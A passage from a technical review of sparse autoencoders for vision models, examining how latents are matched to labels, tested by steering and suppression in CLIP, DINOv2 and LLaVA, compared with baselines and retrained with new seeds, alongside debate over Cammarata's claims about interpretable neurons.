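They recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but they tested a narrow range. The CLIP vectors have 1,024 entries, so the largest dictionary has an expansion factor of only 4, and the smallest has fewer latents than the vector has entries. Fry's dictionary was 16 times as large as their largest. Overfitting may also contribute to the results for birds, since the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed new CUB images less accurately as their dictionaries grew. With DINOv2, larger dictionaries worsened the results less, and the Matryoshka autoencoders even responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

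In TopK autoencoders with 1,024 latents, matching also got worse on both datasets when more than 32 latents were active. On CUB, it was best with 16 or 32. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that autoencoders trained on language models had low precision when many latents were active.

Klotz and colleagues set an upper limit by training a linear classifier for each attribute directly on the original vectors. On the bird attributes, all four types of SAE scored well below these classifiers. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that no small group of latents isolates. The comparison is demanding for the SAEs, which are trained without the labels that the classifiers use. Still, a classifier is the better detector for someone who already knows which attribute to look for and has labels for it.

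### Weak activations and missing labels

Counting every activation above zero as "on" can give a good latent a low score. The koala latent that fires weakly on other grey, furry animals has a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.9, so its F1 is only about 0.3. If only the stronger activations counted, its precision would be 1 and its F1 would be 0.95. The higher score is relevant to someone who wants to find koalas, but the lower one matters to someone who wants to switch the latent off, because that would also affect how the model processes the other animals.

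Klotz and colleagues ignore strength because they don't think a latent should count as interpretable if it represents different things at different strengths. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths. It was competitive on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries, but its matching scores on CUB were close to zero, and the latents it chose responded less well to edits on both datasets. This supports ignoring strength when labels are either present or absent. However, the TAPAScore also records only whether a latent is on or off, which probably favours the on-off method.

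The loss is more serious for properties that vary by degree. If an edit turned noon into dusk and a latent for daylight fell from 5 to 1, the TAPAScore would record no change. Neither dataset has labels for time of day, countries, historical periods or emotions, so most of the latents that make catalogues interesting can't be matched to a label.

Even among birds, a latent may not match the annotators' categories. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" had four top images of orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts. These latents seem to represent orange plumage in general, which is reasonable but isn't the listed attribute. For "purple underparts", none of the top images was correct, probably because so few birds in CUB have them. One top image for "striped breast" showed a striped bird that the annotators had mislabelled.

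### Broad categories

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests for latents that represent categories broader than a single ImageNet class. For example, a latent for whales in general would not perfectly match either "grey whale" or "killer whale". The paper uses WordNet, which arranges ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a hierarchy. The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model.

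For each latent, the researchers list the ImageNet classes that activate it and find the smallest WordNet category containing them all. The latent's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. If only the two whale classes activate a latent, its coverage is 1. If submarines also activate it, the smallest category containing all three is something like "object", which includes nearly all 1,000 classes, so its coverage falls to about 0.003. The researchers acknowledge that a single stray class can lower the score too much.

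| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAEs clearly find more of these categories than expected by chance, although only about one latent in 1,000 qualifies. That figure includes many early layers where hardly any latents fire. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) shows that the class token contains almost no usable information about the image in those layers. At layer 24, most latents fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. The best exception fired on seven of the bird species in ImageNet, or 12 percent of them.

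A latent that fires on only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues also counted latents that fire on several classes. Layer 36 had 90 such latents with full coverage, or 0.7 percent of its dictionary. Their examples include latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. These are all small categories, for which full coverage is easier to achieve, while absorption makes it harder for large ones. A latent for dogs could miss only one of ImageNet's 118 dog classes and keep its coverage above 0.99.

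A low score may also mean that the latent groups things in a way WordNet doesn't. Grandien and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving hierarchies from the SAE itself, using links between parent and child latents. One CLIP latent, which they call "pool", had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Pictures of these have little in common, but the word "pool" connects them, and CLIP learned from captions. No hierarchy of objects would contain that category, so coverage would count the latent as a failure.

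They also use MS to test whether the links make sense, since a specific latent should have a higher MS than the general one above it. For a TopK autoencoder, child latents usually scored higher than their parents. Most of the SAEs produced only two levels, with the clear exception of Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka design, in which a latent for birds led to one for chickens and then to others for roosters, hens and eggs. It also grouped angels with the birds, presumably because of their wings. H-SAE, an autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, did worse on this test, as its child latents usually scored no higher than their parents.

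### Collages with known objects

Incomplete labels are less of a problem when researchers make the images themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, built twelve collections of collages, each from its own set of 9 to 20 objects, such as different gems or cocktails. Each collage contains four objects from its set. The researchers passed the collages through a vision model, averaged its activations over each image and trained an SAE with exactly as many latents as there were objects. Ideally, each object would get its own latent.

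For each object, they search for the latent and activation threshold that most accurately indicate whether the object is present. Unlike Klotz and colleagues, they can therefore ignore weak activations. The table gives the average accuracy for two vision models.

| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Semi-NMF, an older dictionary method | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.83 |
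| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These figures need a baseline because each object is absent from most images. In a collection with 20 objects, each object appears in a fifth of the collages, so a latent that never fires is right 80 percent of the time. With nine objects, it is right 56 percent of the time. An accuracy of 0.81 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and the TopK autoencoder did no better than the older method. F1 scores would have made this clear, because a latent that never fires has an F1 of zero.

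The archetypal autoencoder did much better. Like the one in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, it builds its directions from real activations. In the collages, this restriction seems to help it separate objects that appear only in combination.

It is unclear how far the advantage extends to photographs. Klotz and colleagues object that the collages are visually too simple to test larger SAEs. The benchmark also gives each SAE the correct number of latents, which nobody knows for real photographs. An SAE with too few latents would have to combine several objects in one latent, and an SAE with too many could split one object across several.

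## Changing a latent and watching the model's output

Klotz and colleagues edited images and checked whether latents responded. In an intervention, the researcher instead changes a latent and checks whether the model's output changes. This is the most direct test of whether the model uses the latent. A eucalyptus latent might match the label "koala" perfectly, but if the model recognises koalas just as well with that latent set to zero, the match is no reason to think the model relies on it.

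### The procedure

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the procedure in six steps.

1. The autoencoder turns an activation x into latent values and a reconstruction x̂.
2. Subtracting x̂ from x gives the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.
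3. The researcher changes the value of one latent.
4. The decoder produces a new reconstruction from the changed values.
5. The researcher adds the error back.
6. The rest of the model runs on the result, and the researcher compares its output with the original output.

Suppose the activation is (3.2, 4.1) and the only active latent has the value 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is (3, 4), so the error is (0.2, 0.1). Lowering the latent to 2 changes the reconstruction to (1.2, 1.6), and adding the error gives (1.4, 1.7). The whole procedure is equivalent to

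x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

where z and z′ are the latent's old and new values and d is its direction. The intervention moves the original activation along one direction and leaves everything else alone.

Adding the error back ensures that any difference in the output comes from the edit and not from a poor reconstruction, but it also keeps whatever the autoencoder missed in the activation. If other latents or the error contain information about koalas, the model may still recognise koalas with the koala latent at zero. An unchanged output after zeroing a latent is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

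### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB, and it reached 79.9 percent accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they found a latent whose top images showed blue feathers. When they reduced that latent, the classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

Three other examples follow the same pattern. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the model's output from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a "red feathers" latent changed it from purple finch to field sparrow. In the third example, the output changed from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the Canada warbler's black necklace.

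These answers are more informative than a drop in accuracy, because the new species lacks the property that the researchers suppressed. However, after any disturbance, the model is most likely to mistake a species for a similar one. To check for this, the researchers could have moved the same activations equally far in random directions and counted how often the model's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker.

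In the sand experiment, a linear model trained on DINOv2's output labelled each image patch. A sand latent was suppressed on every patch after layer 11 of 12, and then the last layer and the linear model were run. The patches that had been labelled "sand" became "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. In other pictures, suppressing latents for paintings and toilets removed those labels with little effect elsewhere. Suppressing a car latent also removed a van's label, so "motor vehicle" might be a better name for that latent.

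Stevens and colleagues take the lack of side effects as evidence that the latents work independently. But if suppression means setting the latent to zero, patches where it was already zero can change only through the one remaining attention step. A stricter test would be to suppress "sand" and check whether this damages other information in the sandy patches, such as their distance from the camera.

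The first version of the paper presents these results as individual examples and does not report an average effect over many images. The documentation for its code, *Module contrib.semseg*, outlines a more systematic test, in which the researcher automatically finds latents for each class in the segmentation dataset, suppresses them and records the scores for each class before and after. Those scores would show how typical the sand example is.

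### Pencils, knives and laptops in LLaVA

In the experiments on blue feathers and sand, the researchers trained the final classifier themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* instead tests an existing chatbot, LLaVA, which receives image tokens from CLIP. In this test, the researchers placed an autoencoder with 65,536 latents after layer 22 of CLIP and set one latent to the same value on every token. They didn't change LLaVA's language model.

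LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. Raising a latent for pencils first gave the poem attributes of pencils, and raising it further made the poem only about pencils. Raising other latents brought polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows into titles for scientific articles.

Lowering latents removed objects from LLaVA's descriptions. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA described the knives as wooden utensils when the knife latent was lowered somewhat and left them out when it was lowered further. As the latent for a laptop was lowered, LLaVA similarly described the laptop as a computer monitor, then left it out. In both cases it still mentioned other objects in the picture.

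The researchers suppressed the knife latent by giving it negative values, which the encoder never produces. Setting the latent to zero removes its contribution, while setting it below zero adds the opposite of its direction. The descriptions therefore show that adding this opposite direction can stop LLaVA from mentioning a knife in the image, but not that setting the latent to zero would do the same.

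In a larger test, the researchers asked LLaVA to name in one word what was in the image. They set a latent to 100 and used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the latent's top 16 images.

| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents tested | 1,000 | 10 |
| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Increase relative to the unsteered score | 22% | 25% |
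| Increase as a share of the range between the bounds | 48% | 53% |

The lower bound, 0.185, is the average similarity between an ImageNet class name and a random image. The upper bound, 0.283, is the average for a class name and a picture of that class. Steering raises the score by 0.047, which is about 22 percent of the unsteered score and about 48 percent of the 0.098 range between the bounds. The paper describes the improvement as about 22 percent when considering that range, which understates the effect.

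This is good evidence that many latents push LLaVA's answers towards their top images, especially because the researchers took the first 1,000 latents instead of choosing the best ones. A useful control would compare each steered answer with the top images of a different latent, since steering might produce words that fit photographs better in general. It would also be better to measure the match with an independent model than with CLIP, which supplied the activations. The intervention formula doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so if the unsteered answers came from CLIP's original tokens, some of the difference could come from the reconstruction.

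### Generating pictures from changed latents

With an image generator, a person can see the effect of an intervention directly. Olson and colleagues steered image generators with latents, but Daujotas reported a success rate for a random sample. He passed the changed CLIP image vectors to Kandinsky 2.2, which can generate images from such vectors. At first the images lost some aesthetic quality, so he added the reconstruction error back.

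A standard picture was changed once for each latent, by setting that latent to 7.5 times its highest value in the data. Changing one latent produced a picture of the subject being held, changing another turned the subject into an American robin, and changing a third produced three of something. In a random sample of 200 latents, a person rated 88 percent of the pictures as clearly showing the intended change. The failures tended to involve text or fine compression artefacts, and in these cases the picture stayed close to the original.

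A reviewer rated only 63 percent of labels as good or great, and Gemini had seen these same pictures when it wrote the labels, so the 88 percent figure doesn't show that 88 percent of the labels were right. A fairer test would use pictures that Gemini hadn't seen and ask a person to pick the right label for each from several.

Daujotas also found that an image usually has many active latents for similar things, and that raising just one of them far enough still changes the picture. This is convenient for editing, but it makes it harder to infer how the model normally uses that latent. A latent that normally contributes a small part of "robin" might produce the whole bird when raised to several times its highest value on any photograph.

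He reports no noticeable loss of quality from such edits, though one user of his online demonstration found that the edits quickly pushed the generator out of its normal range. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar problem in another image generator, UnCLIP. When steering started from a white image, ordinary latents tended to produce noisy pictures, while a modified autoencoder produced better ones. Both reports rest on selected examples.

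### How many latents can steer CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often changing a latent has a focused effect. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on a Base-size CLIP, set one latent at a time to 150 on all patches, and compared the resulting image vector with 5,000 words. They then converted the similarities into a probability distribution over the words.

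The steerability score is based on the squared change in each word's probability. It is about 1 if a latent moves all the probability to one word, and 1/10 if it divides the probability equally among ten. A latent counts as steerable if its score is above 0.10, as it was for 1,322 (11 percent) of 12,000 latents sampled from layer 11. About 100 of these moved practically all the probability to one word. For example, raising one latent made the model answer "dragon" whatever the image.

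The other 89 percent may still be meaningful and used. One latent promoted "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", and the researchers think the vocabulary lacked a word for what it represents. If a latent divided its effect equally among 12 such words, it would score 0.08 and fail. A latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5 and pass easily, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether the word fits the latent's top images.

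They found a similar share of steerable units among CLIP's original neurons. When they sampled a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons at layer 11, they could promote about 550 of the 5,000 words with the latents and about 50 with the neurons. But the samples contained about 12,300 latents and only 192 neurons, so the latents reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many units. The autoencoder offers many more controls, but the average latent isn't a better control than the average neuron.

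### Removing latents from CLIP's decisions

Joseph and colleagues also tested suppression, or setting latents to zero, which keeps activations closer to what real images produce. In CelebA, hair colour can cause CLIP to misclassify gender, so the researchers suppressed latents that were more active on images of blond people. They chose these latents by a strict rule and by a relaxed one that allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy for the group CLIP classified least accurately, using the best layer and autoencoder in each case.

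| Suppressed | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Neurons linked to blond hair | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Latents linked to blond hair | 81.1% | 86.7% |

The comparison with random latents makes this better evidence that the model uses the latents than a single successful example would be. The effect is small under the strict rule, though. The reported accuracies move in steps of 0.56 percentage points, which implies about 180 images, so the improvement comes from about six images under the strict rule and about 16 under the relaxed rule. The researchers could also choose from several autoencoders but only one set of neurons, which favours the latents.

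On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, suppressing background latents raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.4 percent to 24.6 percent under the strict rule and to 36.6 percent under the relaxed one. CLIP must therefore either have other sources of information about the background or make mistakes for other reasons.

The effect was clearer for latents associated with writing in pictures. Goh and colleagues showed with the word "iPod" that words in a picture can change how CLIP classifies it. Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary pictures with copies that had misleading words added, and selected 495 latents associated with the added words. Suppressing these latents raised accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words, from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent and from 54 to 79 percent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points.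 This is good evidence that CLIP uses these latents as a group to read misleading words, but it doesn't identify the role of any one latent.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, tested whether latents also matter for ordinary classification. Their autoencoder had 49,152 latents and worked on all the tokens at layer 11 of a Base-size CLIP. For each ImageNet class, they found the latents active on the most patches in its training images. They then either kept only these latents or removed them, and had CLIP choose among the 1,000 class names.

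CLIP's accuracy was 68.25 percent originally, 64.82 percent with all latents kept, and 0.1 percent, the same as guessing, with none. Adding the reconstruction error back would have prevented the drop to 64.82 percent, so the last two figures must come from the reconstruction alone. Removing each class's top latents sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the same number of random latents made little difference until the number was large.

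Removing random latents is a weak control, because most of the 49,152 latents are inactive on any one image and removing an inactive latent does nothing. Lim and colleagues also removed latents that were often active across the whole dataset, which again had little effect. This second control is more convincing because it suggests that accuracy falls from losing information about the class, not just from losing strong activations. The results for *keeping* latents are harder to interpret, because the researchers had to use the correct class to decide which latents to keep, and this selection gives CLIP some help with the answer.

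The same study shows why we can't tell from activations alone how a model uses a latent. The researchers compared CLIP with a version adapted to particular tasks by MaPLe, a method that adds a few trained tokens to the image and text encoders and leaves the original weights unchanged. On flower images, adaptation raised accuracy on the classes used for training from 56 to 88 percent, yet almost the same latents were highly active for each class before and after. The adapted model linked these latents to the right names more often. Satellite photographs were an exception, with about four newly active latents per class.

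### Large values, random directions and simple probes

Researchers often raise latents far above their normal values to make the effect visible. Joseph and colleagues chose 150 because larger values caused no further change. A vision transformer rescales each token before processing it, so eventually only the token's direction matters. If the rest of a token has length 15 and is at right angles to the latent's direction, setting the latent to 150 brings the token within 6 degrees of that direction. Doing this to every patch leaves little of the original image. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some latents may have had diffuse effects because the intervention pushed activations too far from normal.

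Raising a latent even moderately can produce an effect that the model doesn't normally rely on. Suppose the score for "koala" is a + b, where a varies from 0 to 5 across photographs but b is always zero. Raising b would raise the koala score, although b plays no part in recognising koalas in the photographs. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents' directions from real activations, so this extreme case is unlikely, but a latent could still raise the koala score when strengthened and barely affect it at its usual value. Setting a latent to zero on images that naturally activate it is therefore better evidence that the model normally uses it than raising it on a white image.

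Researchers name a latent from its top images, which its encoder determines, but they steer the model along the latent's decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a concept exactly even if the encoder never activates the latent when the concept is present.

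The same audit found that a working latent can look useless if it is pushed in the wrong direction. The first version of the steering test always pushed the latent upwards. In one simple model, the latent pointed the opposite way from the concept, so the push drove the output below zero and a ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was exactly zero until the researchers took the sign into account.

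Strong statistical links to the output can be equally misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested directions in language models, chosen by the size of a coefficient linking them to the model's answer. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect of steering, and they had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the setting. Another measure, the attribution, did predict the effect. The result may not carry over to vision models, but it is a good reason to test the latents that a score selects before calling them causes.

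To show that an effect is specific to a latent, researchers need to compare it with the effects of equally large changes in other directions. A random direction may be too easy a comparison, because it need not resemble any difference between real activations. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT 2* proposes using the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference combines the features on which the two inputs differ. For the blue jay, researchers could subtract one photograph's activation from another's, scale the difference to the length of the original edit, apply it and see which species the classifier chooses. Such controls matter because An and colleagues found that gender latents in images did no better than random latents.

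A linear probe is a harder comparison. Someone with labelled pictures can train a probe to detect blue feathers and push activations along its direction, with the same formula used for a latent. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, explains that latents should in theory give cleaner directions than probes, but cites evidence that they often don't. For language models, *Steering LLMs?* reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. If a probe changes the blue jay's label just as selectively, the result of changing the latent still supports the claim that the classifier uses blue feathers, but gives no reason to prefer the latent's direction. The autoencoder's remaining advantage would be that it found the direction without labelled examples of blue feathers.

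## Comparisons with untrained autoencoders, repeated training and ordinary neurons

Changing a latent is informative only if an equally large change in another direction has a smaller effect. Other evidence about latents also needs comparisons, because an untrained autoencoder might score as well as a trained one, a second training run might produce different latents, and the vision model's own neurons might be just as easy to interpret.

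### Untrained autoencoders and random activations

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with both an untrained TopK SAE, which had random weights, and random activations. They calculated the matching score (agreement with human labels), TAPAScore (response to edited images), MS, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) and CKNNA. To calculate FMS, they trained a predictor to link latents to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in CLIP's vector space remain neighbours after the SAE encodes them.

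| Measure | Untrained SAE, relative to trained | Random activations, relative to trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | near zero | near zero |
| MS | little difference | little difference |
| FMS | little difference on birds, clearer on everyday scenes | little difference on birds, clearer on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | much higher | lower |

An untrained TopK SAE multiplies each image vector by random weights and keeps the largest results. Similar vectors give similar results, so they mostly activate the same latents and remain neighbours. This helps explain the CKNNA result. A high CKNNA shows that the SAE has preserved information about which images are alike, but random weights can do that without any latent representing anything.

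The small dictionaries may partly explain the MS result. The smallest had 128 latents, and most types of SAE had 32 active on each image, so the average latent fired on a quarter of the images. A quarter of all bird photographs will probably not be much more alike than bird photographs in general, however well the SAE was trained. With 4,096 latents, the average latent fires on 0.8 percent of images, but Klotz and colleagues combined the results for all dictionary sizes.

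They also acknowledge that MS was not designed to evaluate a whole SAE. The result is a good reason not to use average MS as evidence that training worked. It is a weaker reason not to use MS to find the most uniform latents within a dictionary, a use that human judgements support. It would help to know how high the *best* latents in an untrained SAE score.

Matching scores need a baseline because they are well above zero by chance alone. An average bird in CUB has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so a typical attribute applies to roughly 10 percent of images. A latent that fired on every image would have a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1 for that attribute, and so an F1 of about 0.19. For TAPAScore, the baseline is an average change close to zero, because a latent unrelated to the edited attribute should switch on about as often as it switches off.

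An untrained SAE is still a weak baseline, because a trained dictionary could beat it on average with a few hundred good latents among thousands of useless ones. A stricter control would train the encoder but leave the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. Chiaburu and colleagues may have accidentally come close to this with the ReLU dictionaries that seem to have hardly changed during training but still had a moderate AIS.

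Another useful control would be to train the SAE normally on a vision model with random weights. A random network may preserve enough of the structure in photographs, where sky is usually blue, smooth and near the top, for an SAE to find a "sky" latent. Such a latent would reflect a regularity in the photographs that the vision model had never learned. Le and colleagues ran a related test when they retrained their network on images without faces.

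### Training the same autoencoder twice

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a different seed produces a different dictionary, the claim "CLIP has a latent for taxidermy" may describe only one training run.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. To check whether two SAEs had learned the same latents, they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a pair as a strict match only if the two latents closely agreed.

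SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but the latents were much less consistent between the shorter and longer training runs. For BatchTopK autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents had a strict match at 5 million tokens, rising to 29 percent at 50 million.

Scores for written descriptions also didn't reliably indicate whether a latent would reappear when someone trained the SAE again. The scores sometimes rose with more data and sometimes fell. Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing varied activations instead of random ones, which gave higher description scores in 79 percent of comparisons but usually made reconstruction worse.

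Changing the amount of data isn't quite the same as repeating a run, but Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed and still got substantially different latents.

These figures come from language models, and some vision SAEs have far less data. Daujotas had 1.4 million image vectors for 163,840 latents, or between eight and nine vectors per latent. The smallest amount of data Ghosh and colleagues tried was 5 million tokens for a language-model SAE with 16,000 latents, or about 300 tokens per latent. Repeating the same images adds training steps but no new images.

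SAEs trained on patch tokens have more training data per latent than those trained on class tokens. The one in *Into the Rabbit Hull* had 261 tokens for each of 1.4 million images, or about 11,000 tokens per latent. Patches from one photograph often show the same thing, so this count overstates the variety of the data. I still expect latents from class-token dictionaries to be less reproducible, and a second training run would be an easy way to check.

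### Why different latents can hold the same information

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must minimise the same loss, there must be enough data to represent that loss accurately, and training must find the minimum. The fourth and most demanding condition is that only one dictionary reaches the minimum, apart from the order of its latents.

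The circle for time of day shows how this last condition can fail. Suppose one run learns latents for noon, 6 pm, midnight and 6 am, and another learns latents for 3 pm, 9 pm, 3 am and 9 am. Both can reconstruct every hour exactly. The first uses one latent for noon and two for 3 pm, and the second does the reverse. If the photographs are spread evenly over the day, the average penalty is the same for both, so the two dictionaries have equal loss.

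Each direction in one run is 45 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a match required 0.9, the two runs would have no latents in common. Yet all eight directions lie in the same plane, so the subspace they span is stable even though the individual latents are not. Either set is enough to work out the time of day.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues' finding that different SAEs span similar spaces. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Much of the instability in real SAEs may therefore concern minor properties, unlike in the clock example, where the unstable latents carry all the information about the hour. This possibility needs testing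 in vision models.

If the same plane appears in every run, it is reasonable to conclude that CLIP represents time of day, but the claim that CLIP has a noon latent would require the noon latent itself to reappear.

Repeated training runs need different random seeds. If Chiaburu and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries started from the same random weights and barely moved from them, their decoder directions would match almost perfectly even if training had found no reproducible features. Even with different seeds, a latent for compression artefacts could reappear in every run without being of much interest.

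### Building the dictionary from real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed the archetypal autoencoder, which did well on the collages, to make dictionaries more stable. Each direction d has to be a weighted average of real activations a₁ to aₙ:

d = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so an archetypal direction always lies among the real activations, whatever the seed. In an ordinary SAE, a latent that rarely fires receives few updates, so its direction may stay close to its random starting point.

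The archetypal rule excludes directions that the data doesn't support, but it may leave several that the data supports equally well. In the clock example, photographs taken at noon and at 3 pm both produce real activations, so the rule allows both dictionaries.

Measuring the improvement also takes some care with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński found an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between CLIP's vectors for different images. Suppose we average ten such vectors, then average ten others, with every pair at a similarity of 0.52. The two averages have a similarity of

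0.52 / ((1 + 9 × 0.52) / 10) ≈ 0.92.

Two unrelated archetypal directions could therefore look like a close match. For DINOv2, whose average similarity is about 0.01, the same calculation gives only 0.09. For CLIP, subtracting the average activation first would largely remove the problem, as would comparing the matches with those between randomly chosen averages.

### The neuron for cats and cars

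An SAE adds a second network to train, check and interpret, so it is worthwhile only if its latents are more useful than the vision model's own neurons. Latents have much higher MS than neurons, but this is weak evidence that they are more useful, because the score's rescaling step lowers the scores of neurons that have negative values. Latents also aren't easy to interpret by default, since only a small minority of those in Fry's dictionary were recognisable.

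In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, argues that the field had been wrong about neurons. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Stevens and colleagues used similar near-miss tests for the Brazil latent. Flames and pool tables are neither cats nor cars, so the neuron's old name was at least incomplete.

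The new name, "V shape", may also be incomplete. Olah and colleagues' original description included cat legs, which fit a V shape less well than faces and car fronts do. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. A good test would measure the neuron's response to round-fronted cars, flat-faced cats, and V shapes in many unrelated settings. If it fired much more strongly on an angular cat than on an equally angular flame, "V shape" would explain only part of its behaviour.

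Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread over several dog neurons. This would be superposition only if later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination, and he says that none do. He knows of no other published circuit of the right form. This removes an important example of superposition in vision models but doesn't show that it never happens in them. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks still show that training can produce it.

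Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and begins responding to related ones as training continues. In a language model, for example, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily miss the connection. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and tracked its least readable neurons, he found that they also came to respond to related patterns in this way.

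The retrained networks are his strongest evidence about vision. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for specific kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller networks should have had more neurons that mix unrelated things.

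These percentages depend on what counts as easily interpretable. The comparison between the old and new networks would be more convincing with a blind test in which people predicted which new images would activate a neuron.

### Replies to Cammarata

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. His concern is fair because almost any set of images can fit a broad enough description, so a description should count only if it also excludes most other images.

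Nanda also worries that we may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that we understand all of it. His example in Hindustan Times is that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks. Goh and colleagues found a real case in CLIP, where the Trump neuron helps to represent Mike Pence. Each neuron in such a combination might have a clear meaning, but we still couldn't learn how the model represents Pence from a list of those meanings.

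Some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two percentages. Cammarata's 2023 project classed about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons as interpretable, while his new audit of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. According to the newsletter thezvi, these figures aren't directly comparable. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, for which Cammarata now puts the figure at about 70 percent in a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase, but the tools and the standard of judgement also changed.

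None of these results compares neurons with SAE latents. The retrained versions of InceptionV1 show that one network's neurons can be more readable than another's, and the V-shape example shows that one neuron can be given a better name. A comparison would require fitting an SAE to the same layer and running the same tests on both neurons and latents. Gorton's SAEs for InceptionV1 found curve latents at angles that no known neuron covered, so an SAE may still add something even when a network's neurons are readable.

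### Two meanings of "neuron"

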